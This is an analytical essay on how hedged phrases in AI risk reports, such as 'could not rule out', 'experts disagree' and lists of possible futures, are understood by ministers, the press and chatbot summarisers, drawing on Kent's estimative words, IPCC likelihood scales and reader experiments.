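Ruling out a danger means bringing its probability below an acceptable level. If a company sets that level at 1%, it has to say "could not rule out" whether the probability is 2% or 90%, so the phrase does not show how likely the danger is. Whether a company has to use the phrase also depends heavily on the quality of its tests. By the formula above, someone who starts out thinking a danger is 30% likely needs a clean result from a test that would catch about 98% of real dangers to lower that estimate to 1%. Few tests of AI models could be relied on to catch that many, especially if some models recognise the tests. A company with a strict standard and ordinary tests would therefore have to say "could not rule out" about many harmless models too.

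What the company was trying to rule out matters just as much. In their list of developments since the first edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the models might "meaningfully help novices", but in the executive summary they write only "assist novices". Hardly anyone could rule out some assistance, because a good textbook or a search engine also assists. Ministers are concerned with whether the help is meaningful, which is harder to answer and would require agreement on how much uplift counts as meaningful.

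The additional safeguards show little about how likely the companies thought the harm was, because a cheap precaution against a very large harm can be worth taking even at a low probability. An alarmed reader may assume that companies rarely spend money on dangers they consider remote, and so take the safeguards and the phrase "could not rule out" as an admission that the models probably help people to make weapons. A calmer reader may make the reverse mistake and conclude from the word "precautionary" that the danger is small. OpenAI's lack of definitive evidence, like any clean result from a test of unknown strength, is weak evidence of safety.

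The companies' statements don't contradict the trial, although they concern some of the same models in the same year. The researchers looked for proof that AI helps beginners, the companies looked for proof that it does not, and neither found it. Both results left the question open, but a minister may relax after hearing only about the trial or panic after hearing only about the companies.

### "Experts disagree"

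Bengio and colleagues write that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". Suppose five experts put that likelihood at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. Their median (middle) estimate is 10% and their mean (average) is 21%. Readers can't work out either figure from "varies greatly", which would also describe a group in which four experts say 1% and the fifth says 60%. That group's median is 1% and its mean is about 13%.

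The choice between median and mean matters. If the most worried of the first five experts raised their estimate from 60% to 90%, the median would stay at 10% and the mean would rise to 27%. Using the median keeps one eccentric estimate from skewing the result, but it also leaves out how high the highest estimates are. A minister who considers all five experts equally credible and wants to weigh the expected harm should use the mean.

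Whether the disagreement matters depends on the decision. A measure that would prevent the harm entirely, and would cost 0.5% of the damage the harm would do, is worth the money at any probability above 0.5%, so all five experts' estimates support it. If the measure cost 15% of the damage, three of the estimates and the median would count against it, while the other two estimates and the mean would count in favour. A reader who learns only that experts disagree cannot tell these two situations apart, and may wait for a consensus before adopting the cheap measure, even though all five estimates already support it.

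It also helps to know what the experts disagree about. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about its three requirements: capabilities, propensity and deployment. The interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had also traced disagreement about severe risks to different expectations about what steps society will take to limit them and how well those steps will work.

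A low estimate can be misleading when the reason for it is left out. One expert may say 5% because they expect governments to take the danger seriously. A minister who hears "5%" and decides that no action is necessary has removed one of the reasons for the low figure. Another expert may say 5% because they think the technology will never be capable enough, and that estimate does not depend on what the minister does. A sentence about expert disagreement would group both as optimists, even though their reasons differ.

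A caveat can make experts seem further apart than they are. Bengio wrote in the interim report that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". The same person could think a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome and still think extremely rapid progress is possible. Only the experts who think rapid progress is likely contradict the first group, and a reader cannot tell how many there are.

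A statement of disagreement can be more helpful, even without probabilities, if it explains what the disagreement is about. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. A minister can watch for evidence on both. Someone who reads only that economists disagree may assume that they are evenly split or that nobody knows anything, but disagreement alone doesn't show either.

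### "Could slow, continue or accelerate"

The last form of caveat is a list of possible futures. In their executive summary, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that progress before 2030 "could slow or plateau", continue or accelerate dramatically. The chapter that supports this sentence uses four scenarios from the OECD. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) built them in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* from published research, expert interviews and extrapolations of past trends, using information available up to October 2025. The table's historical comparisons come from Bengio and colleagues, who print them beside the scenarios.

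| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need detailed instructions and checking | The speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off |
| Progress slows | Act as useful assistants on clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
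| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on computers that might take a person a month, with only high-level direction | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years over five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, and pursue broad goals that they can revise themselves | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

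Hobbs and colleagues state that "probabilities are not assigned to the different scenarios", because the future course of AI is too uncertain. They call all four scenarios plausible only in the sense that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of them, so the likelihood of each is as unknown as it was for the companies' models. The experts they consulted agreed, and had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress. Several of those experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also worked on the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, so their agreement is not an independent check on that report's account of the future.

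A reader without other information may treat the items on such a list as equally likely, or settle on the one in the middle. Treating them as equally likely produces different forecasts from the same evidence, depending on how the list groups the outcomes. The executive summary has three items, with slowing and stalling combined into one, so equal shares would give dramatic acceleration a 33% chance and slowing or stalling another 33%. The OECD list has four items because it separates slowing from stalling, so equal shares would give acceleration 25% and slowing or stalling 50%.

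Choosing which scenarios to list is also a judgement about likelihood, even when no probabilities are given. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its scenarios under three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. A key finding is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase". The OECD list includes a future in which they largely stop increasing. Someone who reads only the UK document would not learn that another group of experts considered this plausible.

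Bengio and colleagues write in their introduction that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", which suggests that only a minority expects a complete stall. They also conclude that shortages of energy or chips are unlikely to stop computing power from growing before 2030 if investment holds up. But they do not know whether it will, or whether more computing power will keep producing better systems, and they see little consensus among experts on which outcome is most likely. A reader can reasonably give a stall less than an equal share of the probability, but the report does not estimate how much less.

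The Forecasting Research Institute supplied numerical forecasts, but on narrower questions. Experts saw a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% of them by 2030. Their median forecast was that training and running AI systems would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Neither forecast can be turned into a probability for one of the OECD scenarios. High scores in mathematics would fit several of the scenarios, because experts disagree about whether progress in mathematics and programming will carry over to other kinds of work.

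The closest thing to a probability for dramatic acceleration comes from a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues discuss in the same chapter. Participants estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a talent for prediction. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues do not specify which group they mean, but it is presumably the superforecasters, since 18% is below the AI experts' original 20%.

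These figures are estimates of the chance of a burst of rapid progress, while the OECD's fourth scenario describes the level that AI reaches by 2030, so a minister could not simply attach 8% or 20% to it. The forecasters may also be wrong, and a pilot study is a weak basis for policy. But a minister who knew the figures would know that one group put the chance of rapid acceleration at 20% and another at about 8%. A minister who read only "could accelerate dramatically" could not tell whether the experts meant one chance in two or one in a thousand.

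## How readers understand qualified statements

Psychologists have tested how people read hedged statements in climate and intelligence reports, mostly by asking what probability they attach to words such as "unlikely". No known experiment has tested how officials or the public read a passage from a consensus report on AI risk. Conclusions about how ministers read those reports therefore rest on studies of reports on other topics, and are more reliable for some kinds of caveat than for others.

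### A "serious possibility" in 1951

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated how likely the Soviet bloc was to invade Yugoslavia that year. They could not determine what the Kremlin would do, but concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and an interagency committee had reviewed and approved the final text.

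A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then put the question to the other board members, whose answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

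Kent tells this story in *Words of Estimative Probability*, which he wrote almost fourteen years later. The disagreement inside the board disturbed Kent more than the chairman's surprise. The chairman could not have read the phrase correctly, because the people who agreed on it had meant different things by it. Loose wording lets people with opposed views accept the same sentence, as the drafting of the AI reports suggests. In Kent's case, the members did not even know they disagreed.

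This example is one phrase, recalled by someone arguing for a remedy, but it was not an isolated case. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people understood the vocabulary of intelligence reports and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

Kent's remedy was a chart that tied words to odds. He and a colleague first tried to attach a number to each of eleven phrases, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and they thought readers would miss them anyway. They settled on five grades between certainty and impossibility. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. "Probably not", with "unlikely" as a synonym, meant 30%, give or take about 10. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted the chart. He conceded one of their arguments, that many readers are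 poets too and take only a general impression from a sentence, however exactly its author chose the words.

Kent also wanted to keep the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He compared this to a ten-horse race, in which it is possible that any horse will win, even the one with three legs. But he admitted that in everyday speech "possible" often means fairly improbable, say below 40, 30 or 20%.

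The two meanings lead to different conclusions about AI. When the OECD calls its four scenarios "plausible", it means nearly what Kent wanted "possible" to mean. A minister who reads the word in its everyday sense will assume the odds are low, and may treat a danger as remote when nobody has measured its likelihood. Kent also worried that readers who see many trivial "possibles" will stop noticing the ones that call for contingency plans. He offered no test of this, though anyone who has read a long list of risks may recognise the problem.

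### The IPCC's words for likelihood

Kent gave up on printing his chart in every estimate. The IPCC did adopt a scale of this kind, and it prints the scale in its reports. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out these seven terms:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
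| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability ranges overlap. An outcome with a 5% probability is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so calling an outcome "unlikely" does not rule out a much lower probability.

A second scale, from "very low" to "very high", expresses confidence. It reflects how much evidence supports a finding, how good that evidence is and how consistent it is. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence is not a probability. Scientists can have high confidence that something is unlikely. A reader who confuses the two scales will take "low confidence" in a finding that something is dangerous to mean that the danger is small, when it means that the evidence is poor.

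The IPCC's likelihood scale does not cover every statement. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. Where scientists poorly understand the processes behind a quantity, authors should not assign even a level of confidence, and should instead describe the evidence and agreement, for example as "limited evidence, low agreement". Much of what the AI reports say about future loss of control would probably fall into this category. Many of the reports' caveats would therefore have no number on the IPCC's scale, unless their authors polled experts, which the guidance accepts as a basis for a likelihood.

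### What a typical reader makes of "very unlikely"

A published scale helps only if readers use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether they do, using 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of which the researchers had reworded. For each sentence, volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest probabilities that seemed consistent with the sentence.

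The study had four groups. The first saw only the sentences, as would a reader who had never heard of the IPCC's scale. The second saw the scale at the start and could reopen it at any time by clicking a button. The third saw the IPCC's full numerical range next to the probability term in every sentence, and the fourth saw a narrower range within it.

The IPCC called a large, abrupt change in a major system of ocean currents "very unlikely" this century, meaning a probability below 10%. Volunteers who saw no numbers in the text, including those who could consult the scale, gave a median estimate of 33% for "very unlikely". The median fell to 17% among those who saw numbers beside the words. These figures combine estimates for three sentences that used the phrase, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term.

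An error of this size can change a decision. Suppose the change in the currents would do $100 billion of damage, and that spending $20 billion now would prevent it. At the authors' probability of 10%, the expected damage is $10 billion, so the spending is not worthwhile. A reader who understands "very unlikely" as 33% expects $33 billion of damage and approves the spending. When the sentence includes numbers, the typical reader expects $17 billion of damage and correctly rejects the spending.

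When the text had no numbers, the median was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the IPCC's upper limits for these terms are 33% and 10%. With numbers beside the words, the medians were 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". The typical error was smaller for "very likely", which the IPCC uses for probabilities above 90%. Its median was 86% without numbers and 90% with them.

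Giving readers access to the scale helped less than putting numbers in the sentence. Excluding "more likely than not", which the IPCC's guidelines did not list, only 6% of the first group's ranges lay wholly inside the IPCC's ranges, compared with about 14% in the group that could consult the scale. This is discouraging because these volunteers had nothing else to do and the scale was one click away, and a busy minister is unlikely to look harder.

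The 2009 volunteers were a convenience sample from one university town, but later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the sentences either with the scale or with the numbers always beside the words. Putting the numbers beside the words brought readings closer to the IPCC's meaning and helped people tell the terms apart. It also made interpretations more consistent across languages, which matters for any report that governments will read in translation.

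Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the public in this research took "very unlikely" to mean 41% and "very likely" to mean 62%, on average. By those figures, readers' estimates are off by about 30 points for both phrases, so the small error for "very likely" in Illinois may not be typical. According to Mother Jones, a nationally representative sample of Americans showed the same tendency in 2012.

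### Why the readings drift towards the middle

Careless answers may explain some of this drift. "Very unlikely" belongs near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100%, so mistakes in placing it have far more room to go up than down, which raises the mean. They have less effect on the median, which was still 33% in Illinois. Budescu and colleagues had also turned one of the three "very unlikely" sentences into a double negative, saying it was very unlikely that heatwaves would *not* become more frequent. That could have confused people, but the answers to the other two sentences were similar, which suggests that it was not the main cause.

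The topic of the sentence probably contributes too. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) used answers from more than 300 Americans who had judged the four main phrases outside any sentence. The range that best separated "very unlikely" from "unlikely" was 0 to 15%, not far from the IPCC's 0 to 10%. A dividing line between two phrases is not an average, so it isn't directly comparable with Mother Jones' 41%. Still, people seem to have a lower probability in mind for the phrase alone than they report when it appears in a claim about the climate.

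One possible reason is that readers mix what the authors meant with their own beliefs. The Illinois volunteers were supposed to estimate the authors' probability, but someone who thinks the ocean currents are in trouble may find it hard to write down 5%. Ho and colleagues report that in one study, people's readings of the IPCC's statements varied with their ideology, environmental attitudes and political affiliation. Budescu and colleagues looked for such differences in 2009 and found no consistent pattern, though their sample was much smaller.

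If readers interpret hedges about AI to fit their existing views, the same hedge could reassure a minister who thinks the danger is hype and worry one who fears it. Each would come away more certain that the experts agreed with them. The 2009 experiment cannot show whether this happens, because the volunteers read isolated sentences and the researchers did not ask them whether their views had changed.

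The experiment did not measure trust either. A reader may understand that "very unlikely" means less than 10% and still doubt the figure, or think less of scientists who admit they are unsure. A minister who understands a report better may still not act on it. Numbers could even reduce trust if readers think they imply more precision than the evidence supports. Budescu gives this as a reason people avoid using numbers.

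Ho and colleagues tried another remedy, which was to base the scale on how readers ordinarily use the terms. They used the American answers to set new boundaries between the terms, then checked how many British and Australian readings of the IPCC's sentences fell within them. About a quarter of the readings matched the IPCC's scale, while 41 to 50% matched the new scales, so at least half still fell outside. Some of the improvement arose because the new scales have wider ranges at the ends, where the IPCC's are narrow, and wider ranges are easier to match.

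### Professionals who work with these words

Ministers read reports differently from students because they have advisers, some of whom handle uncertain reports for a living. Of the groups in these experiments, intelligence analysts are the most like these advisers. Ho and colleagues recruited 34 Canadian analysts attending a training course and compared them with 27 British analysts who had done a similar task. The Canadians rated how well each probability from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, could substitute for each of eight phrases.

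On average, the Canadian analysts gave 19% as the probability that best fitted "very unlikely", and the British analysts gave 18% for "highly unlikely". Both figures are well below the Illinois volunteers' 33% but almost twice the top of the IPCC's range. The difference between analysts and volunteers may not be due to professional training, because the analysts judged the phrases on their own, while the volunteers judged sentences about the climate.

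The analysts also differed widely among themselves. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around the average, was about 25 percentage points for both groups. The Canadians put a "remote chance" at 23%, slightly higher than "very unlikely".

Official scales did not help the British analysts much. Ho and colleagues compared the scales used by the UK's Defence Intelligence and the US National Intelligence Council and found that the two gave different probability ranges for every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 15 to 20% on the British scale and 20 to 45% on the American. For most phrases, the British analysts' own usage was closer to the American scale than to the British one.

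An official who read a climate assessment, a British intelligence report and an American one could therefore find three official definitions of "unlikely". The AI reports would add a fourth use of the word, which has no published range if Bommasani is right that the field has no equivalent of the IPCC's scale. Experience with hedged reports may then mislead readers, because they will apply a definition from another field and have no reason to suspect that it is the wrong one.

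Analysts write reports more often than they decide what to do about them, so their answers are weak evidence of how ministers weigh a caveat against cost, politics and other business. Kent's chairman is a better example of a policymaker, and he asked the author what the phrase meant, which few of the experiments allow. Ministers who can question a scientist can correct a misreading, so the experiments may overstate the harm for them, but ministers who read only a summary don't have that opportunity.

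### Which way the wording pushes a reader of an AI report

The best-supported effect is that readers interpret probability terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. For low probabilities, this counts against the complaint about false reassurance. If an AI report called loss of control before 2030 "very unlikely", many readers would probably think the danger greater than the authors did. But readers of a report that called some serious harm "very likely" would probably think it less certain than the authors did, and be too calm.

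The effect may not apply to the February sentence. "Current systems lack the capabilities" contains no word for likelihood, and the experiments concern only statements that contain one. Readers have no obvious reason to interpret an unqualified statement as closer to 50%. Since the clause about improvement is vague, they seem likely to come away with a firm belief about the present and a vague one about the future, as the complaint describes, but nobody has measured this.

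The outcome a sentence names can also influence readers. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite research in which people judged a 10% chance of dying more negatively than a 90% chance of surviving, although the two are the same. They advise authors to consider stating both. Probabilities expressed in words may have a similar effect. "It is unlikely that people will lose control" and "there is a small chance that people will lose control" could both describe a probability of 10%, but the first encourages readers to think of reasons why it won't happen and the second of reasons why it might. Many caveats in the AI reports take the first form, saying that systems "lack" a capability, a danger is "not yet" feasible, or studies found "no" effect. If framing affects how people read words as it does numbers, these caveats should tend to reassure readers.

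The severity of an outcome also matters, though the direction of its effect is harder to predict. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may adjust the meaning of likelihood words to how bad they think the consequences would be. Budescu and colleagues attribute this finding to Patt and Schrag, who suspected that such differences lead the public to underestimate the probabilities in the IPCC's reports. That could happen if readers assume that scientists choose stronger words for worse disasters, and discount the words to compensate. Dread could instead make an "unlikely" catastrophe feel more probable than an "unlikely" nuisance. Readers may therefore not apply the same scale to human extinction and job losses, even when a report uses the same likelihood words for both.

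Budescu and colleagues also found that volunteers gave "likely" a significantly higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. They suggest this may be because the first event is vague. Readers can decide for themselves what counts as extreme, and a loose definition makes the event easier to believe in. The two events differ in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive. But the same effect may apply to "loss of control", which is vaguer than either event and which the Bletchley reports and the UN panel define differently. A minister who imagines an episode like the one at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 will find a warning much more credible than a minister who imagines the permanent end of human authority, and neither may realise that they have different events in mind.

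Kent's horse-race example suggests how readers might misjudge a list of possible futures. Someone who knows only that any of ten horses could win might give each a one-in-ten chance, even if one has three legs. Budescu and colleagues tested single sentences, so their results can't show whether ministers do this with the OECD's scenarios. Giving dramatic acceleration an equal share would probably overstate its chances, judging by the forecasts that Bengio and colleagues report, but a reader who expected steady progress and dismissed the other scenarios would understate them.

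### Experiments with texts about AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is written for policymakers, but the published experiments on AI risk mostly concern other readers and other texts. These experiments give some evidence of how easily opinions on AI change, which matters if the report's least experienced readers are the ones at risk.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at Harvard University in March 2026, before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees estimated the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment. Those who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most, with 60% raising them and none lowering them, while 20% of self-described experts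 lowered theirs and none raised them. After the event, the median estimate for the whole group was 70%.

Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the survey. People who chose to attend such an event may also have been unusually open to its argument, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the argument's effect from the wish to give the expected answer. The result still fits the claim that people with little background depend heavily on what they are told, because they have few beliefs to weigh it against. But these newcomers heard a vivid warning, and a cautious report may move such readers much less in either direction. The experts' response also shows that a strong claim can put off readers who know the field.

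A much larger study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used written texts in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. It tested whether warnings about a distant catastrophe make people less alert to present problems such as biased decisions. According to the University of Zurich, texts about existential threats increased fear of such threats, but people remained much more worried about present problems.

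The caveat may be why the minister who reads the February summary ranks loss of control below scams and deepfakes. But the minister could also have held those priorities already and kept them regardless of the caveat. The people in these experiments put present harms first even after reading about existential threats in texts meant to raise concern. To show that the caveat affects the ranking, a researcher would have to find that ministers rank loss of control higher when they read a version without it.

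Readers of the February sentence may not worry much more if they are also given dates or told how fast AI is improving. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by Menon and Zhang on how information about timing affects attitudes to automation. People worried little about losing jobs to AI even when told that it could happen soon. The experiment did not test whether they believed the forecasts, and disbelief would explain the result as well as indifference would. Job losses are also more familiar than loss of control, so people may already have had settled views about them.

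Researchers have paid less attention to whether readers understand documents about AI risk. In *RiskRAG* (2025), people read a risk report on one AI model, wrote an email based on it and answered questions about it, then answered the same questions about a report on another model. They rated a new kind of report 4.17 on average for explaining risks in an easily understandable way, compared with 3.75 for a standard one. But a document can seem clear to someone who has misunderstood it, as "serious possibility" presumably did to all of Kent's board members.

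*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer in design. The researchers randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that avoided existential risk. None was a hedged summary of what many experts could jointly support, and the readers were specialists, who are least likely to need such a summary.

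Evidence about officials is even scarcer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, and its authors knew of only one earlier study of what US policymakers thought about AI, a survey of 690 local officials. None of these surveys tested how officials read a report. The paper also mentions a comparison in which US voters considered society-wide risks from AI more likely and more serious than AI experts did. If officials resemble voters, many of them start out more worried than the experts, and a cautious report might correct an exaggerated fear as often as it falsely reassures them.

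An experiment to test the complaint would not be hard to design. Some officials would read the February sentence as published, while others would read it with the doubling time for agents' tasks added. All of them would then estimate the probability of loss of control by 2030. If their answers varied as much as the intelligence analysts' did, with a standard deviation of about 25 points, roughly 100 officials per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the 5% significance level. A third version without the caveat would show whether removing it causes false alarm. The survey of 690 local officials suggests that researchers could find enough participants, though national ministers would be harder to recruit.

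## What happens to caveats in summaries, headlines and politics

The second *International AI Safety Report* is about 150 pages long, excluding references, and few ministers will read all of it. Most will learn its findings from an executive summary, a press release, a news story or a chatbot's answer, and whoever shortened the text will have decided which caveats to keep.

### One coding result at several lengths

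In the key developments listed near the front of the International AI Safety Report (2026), Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. According to the press release for the same edition, leading systems can complete some software engineering tasks that would take a person "multiple hours". A reader who compared the two might suspect a mistake.

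Both can be true, because they almost certainly rest on different success rates. The half-hour figure is for an 80% success rate. The press release gives no rate, but its "multiple hours" is closest to the report's figure for a 50% success rate, which is just over two hours. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article about an earlier update to the report, gave both the two-hour figure and the 50% rate. The press release would still be accurate at a much lower rate, since a system that finishes one in ten four-hour tasks can do "some" of them.

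Lowering the required success rate from 80% to 50% makes the task about five times longer. At the report's doubling time of seven months, fivefold growth takes about 16 months. A minister who reads only the press release will therefore picture systems about 16 months more advanced than a minister who reads the list will, though both are reading about the same systems. The executive summary gives no task length, so it would not resolve the difference.

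The versions then spread separately. Vietnam Investment Review reprinted the press release's sentence word for word. The day after publication, the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, a London think tank, put out a briefing, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that dropped the word "some" and stated that AI systems can complete tasks that take programmers multiple hours. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* used a projection from the full text, that AI could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 if the trend continues. Its readers would therefore expect by 2027 a capability that readers of the press release believed AI had already reached in 2025.

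A short summary can keep a caveat. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reported that AI agents could complete various software tasks but could not yet manage the complex work and long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs.

The press release does not mention loss of control, so its readers miss both the reassurance that current systems lack the necessary capabilities and the warning that they are improving. It is more precise than the executive summary about biological weapons, because it keeps the word "meaningfully" in the statement that companies could not rule out their models helping novices.

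### Headlines on the same documents

In February 2025, Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* covered Yoshua Bengio's presentation of the first edition in Paris. The headline attributes the warning to the report, but the article presents loss of control as Bengio's own longer-term fear, along with the possibility that humanity could disappear within ten years. The report had found broad agreement that AI at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and wide disagreement about how likely it was in the next several years, but the article mentions neither. A picture caption also credits the report with pushing for tighter regulation, which Bengio had called for in his own name but the report had not.

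A reader of that article could reasonably believe that a hundred experts had jointly warned of extinction. This mistake arose because Bengio, who also campaigns on AI risk, discussed both the report and his own fears at one event. It is the opposite of the mistake described in the complaint about false reassurance.

A year later, Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* opened with the statement that the trajectory of AI remains "deeply uncertain". It kept the caveat that AI systems are not yet capable of loss of control, but added that the evidence cannot show "when or how they would pass this threshold". Bengio and colleagues had written that the evidence was insufficient to determine *whether* and how today's capabilities would grow into such a risk. The change is a small slip in an otherwise careful article, but "when" makes the outcome sound certain and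 leaves only the date open.

heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, on the same edition, ran under a headline calling existing safety practices "insufficient". In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues describe technical safeguards as improving but still significantly limited. A line that Computer Weekly quotes from the report is more tentative still, since it calls it unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems. heise online turned that open question into a verdict. It also told readers that the risk of losing control "still exists", without mentioning that current systems lack the capabilities for it.

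heise online made a different kind of change to the finding on jobs. Bengio and colleagues wrote that early evidence "shows no effect on overall employment". In heise online's version, early signs suggest that overall employment "may not decrease". A finding about the present has become a mild forecast, and a reassuring one. The English article is a translation from German, so the translation may be to blame, but an official who read it in English would be misled all the same.

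The UN panel's report of July 2026 led to the oddest headline. UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports that Bengio said at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, either on its own or through malicious users. A Reuters story on The Jerusalem Post's site quotes him accurately, but the page's title is *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, which turns aRemark about the limits of science into a warning of harm to science. The visible headline above the story is correct, and warns that AI is outpacing scientific understanding and government policy. The wrong title is in the page's metadata, which browser tabs and some social networks display, so a person who shared the article could pass on the error without seeing it.

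The text of the Reuters story is good evidence that a wire agency can be more cautious than an institution's own news service. Reuters wrote that the pace of progress was "potentially allowing" systems to complete work that takes people days or weeks, while UN News wrote that agents "will soon complete" such tasks. But Reuters also applied the doubling time of four to seven months to AI's "task complexity" in general, when the panel had given it for certain software tasks.

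Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, tried to tell journalists how to read the hedges. In a transcript that the United Nations produced with speech recognition, she calls the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty scientists who have to agree do not drift toward the most alarming claim. This usefully corrects anyone who takes a consensus text as the worst case. But members who expect progress to stall also had to give up claims that the others would not accept, so the text can understate the case for optimism too.

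She also said that progress was accelerating. Her example was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, on which the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Two scores can show that progress was fast, but it takes at least three to show that it sped up. Later in the same briefing, Bengio stressed that nobody knew what would happen next. He said companies might "hit a wall" the following month, or AI might speed up its own development. Journalists could have quoted either co-chair and represented the launch accurately.

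These few articles are of interest because their wording differs from the originals, so they cannot show how often the press gets caveats wrong. Most of the changes made the danger sound greater or more certain, as one would expect from outlets that need clicks. But testing that explanation would require a systematic sample of coverage, including stories that editors rejected because "not yet" seemed uninteresting.

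### Summaries by language models

An official short of time may ask a chatbot to summarize the report. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, preserve the scope of scientific findings. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles.

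They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("the drug is effective" for a result about certain patients), used the present tense for something that happened in one study, or recommended an action. Dropping "some" from the sentence about programming is the first kind of change, and crediting the report with a call for regulation is the third.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% had a broad conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries that had one, first when the researchers asked only for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

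| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee can only guess why. They found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the original abstracts. Among the other models, newer ones mostly did worse than older ones. Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, reduced the problem considerably, but many chatbots do not let users change it.

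The researchers compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by medical experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The odds ratio is larger than the ratio of percentages. If, for example, 30% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, about 68% of the models' summaries would, a little over twice as many. The experts were also writing for other specialists, which made them a stricter comparison than a typical press office.

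Utrecht University's press release for the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, itself overgeneralised the results. It said that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether a conclusion was broader than the original, not whether it was inaccurate, and they note that broad conclusions can be justified. The 73% figure comes from one model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, under the instruction that backfired.

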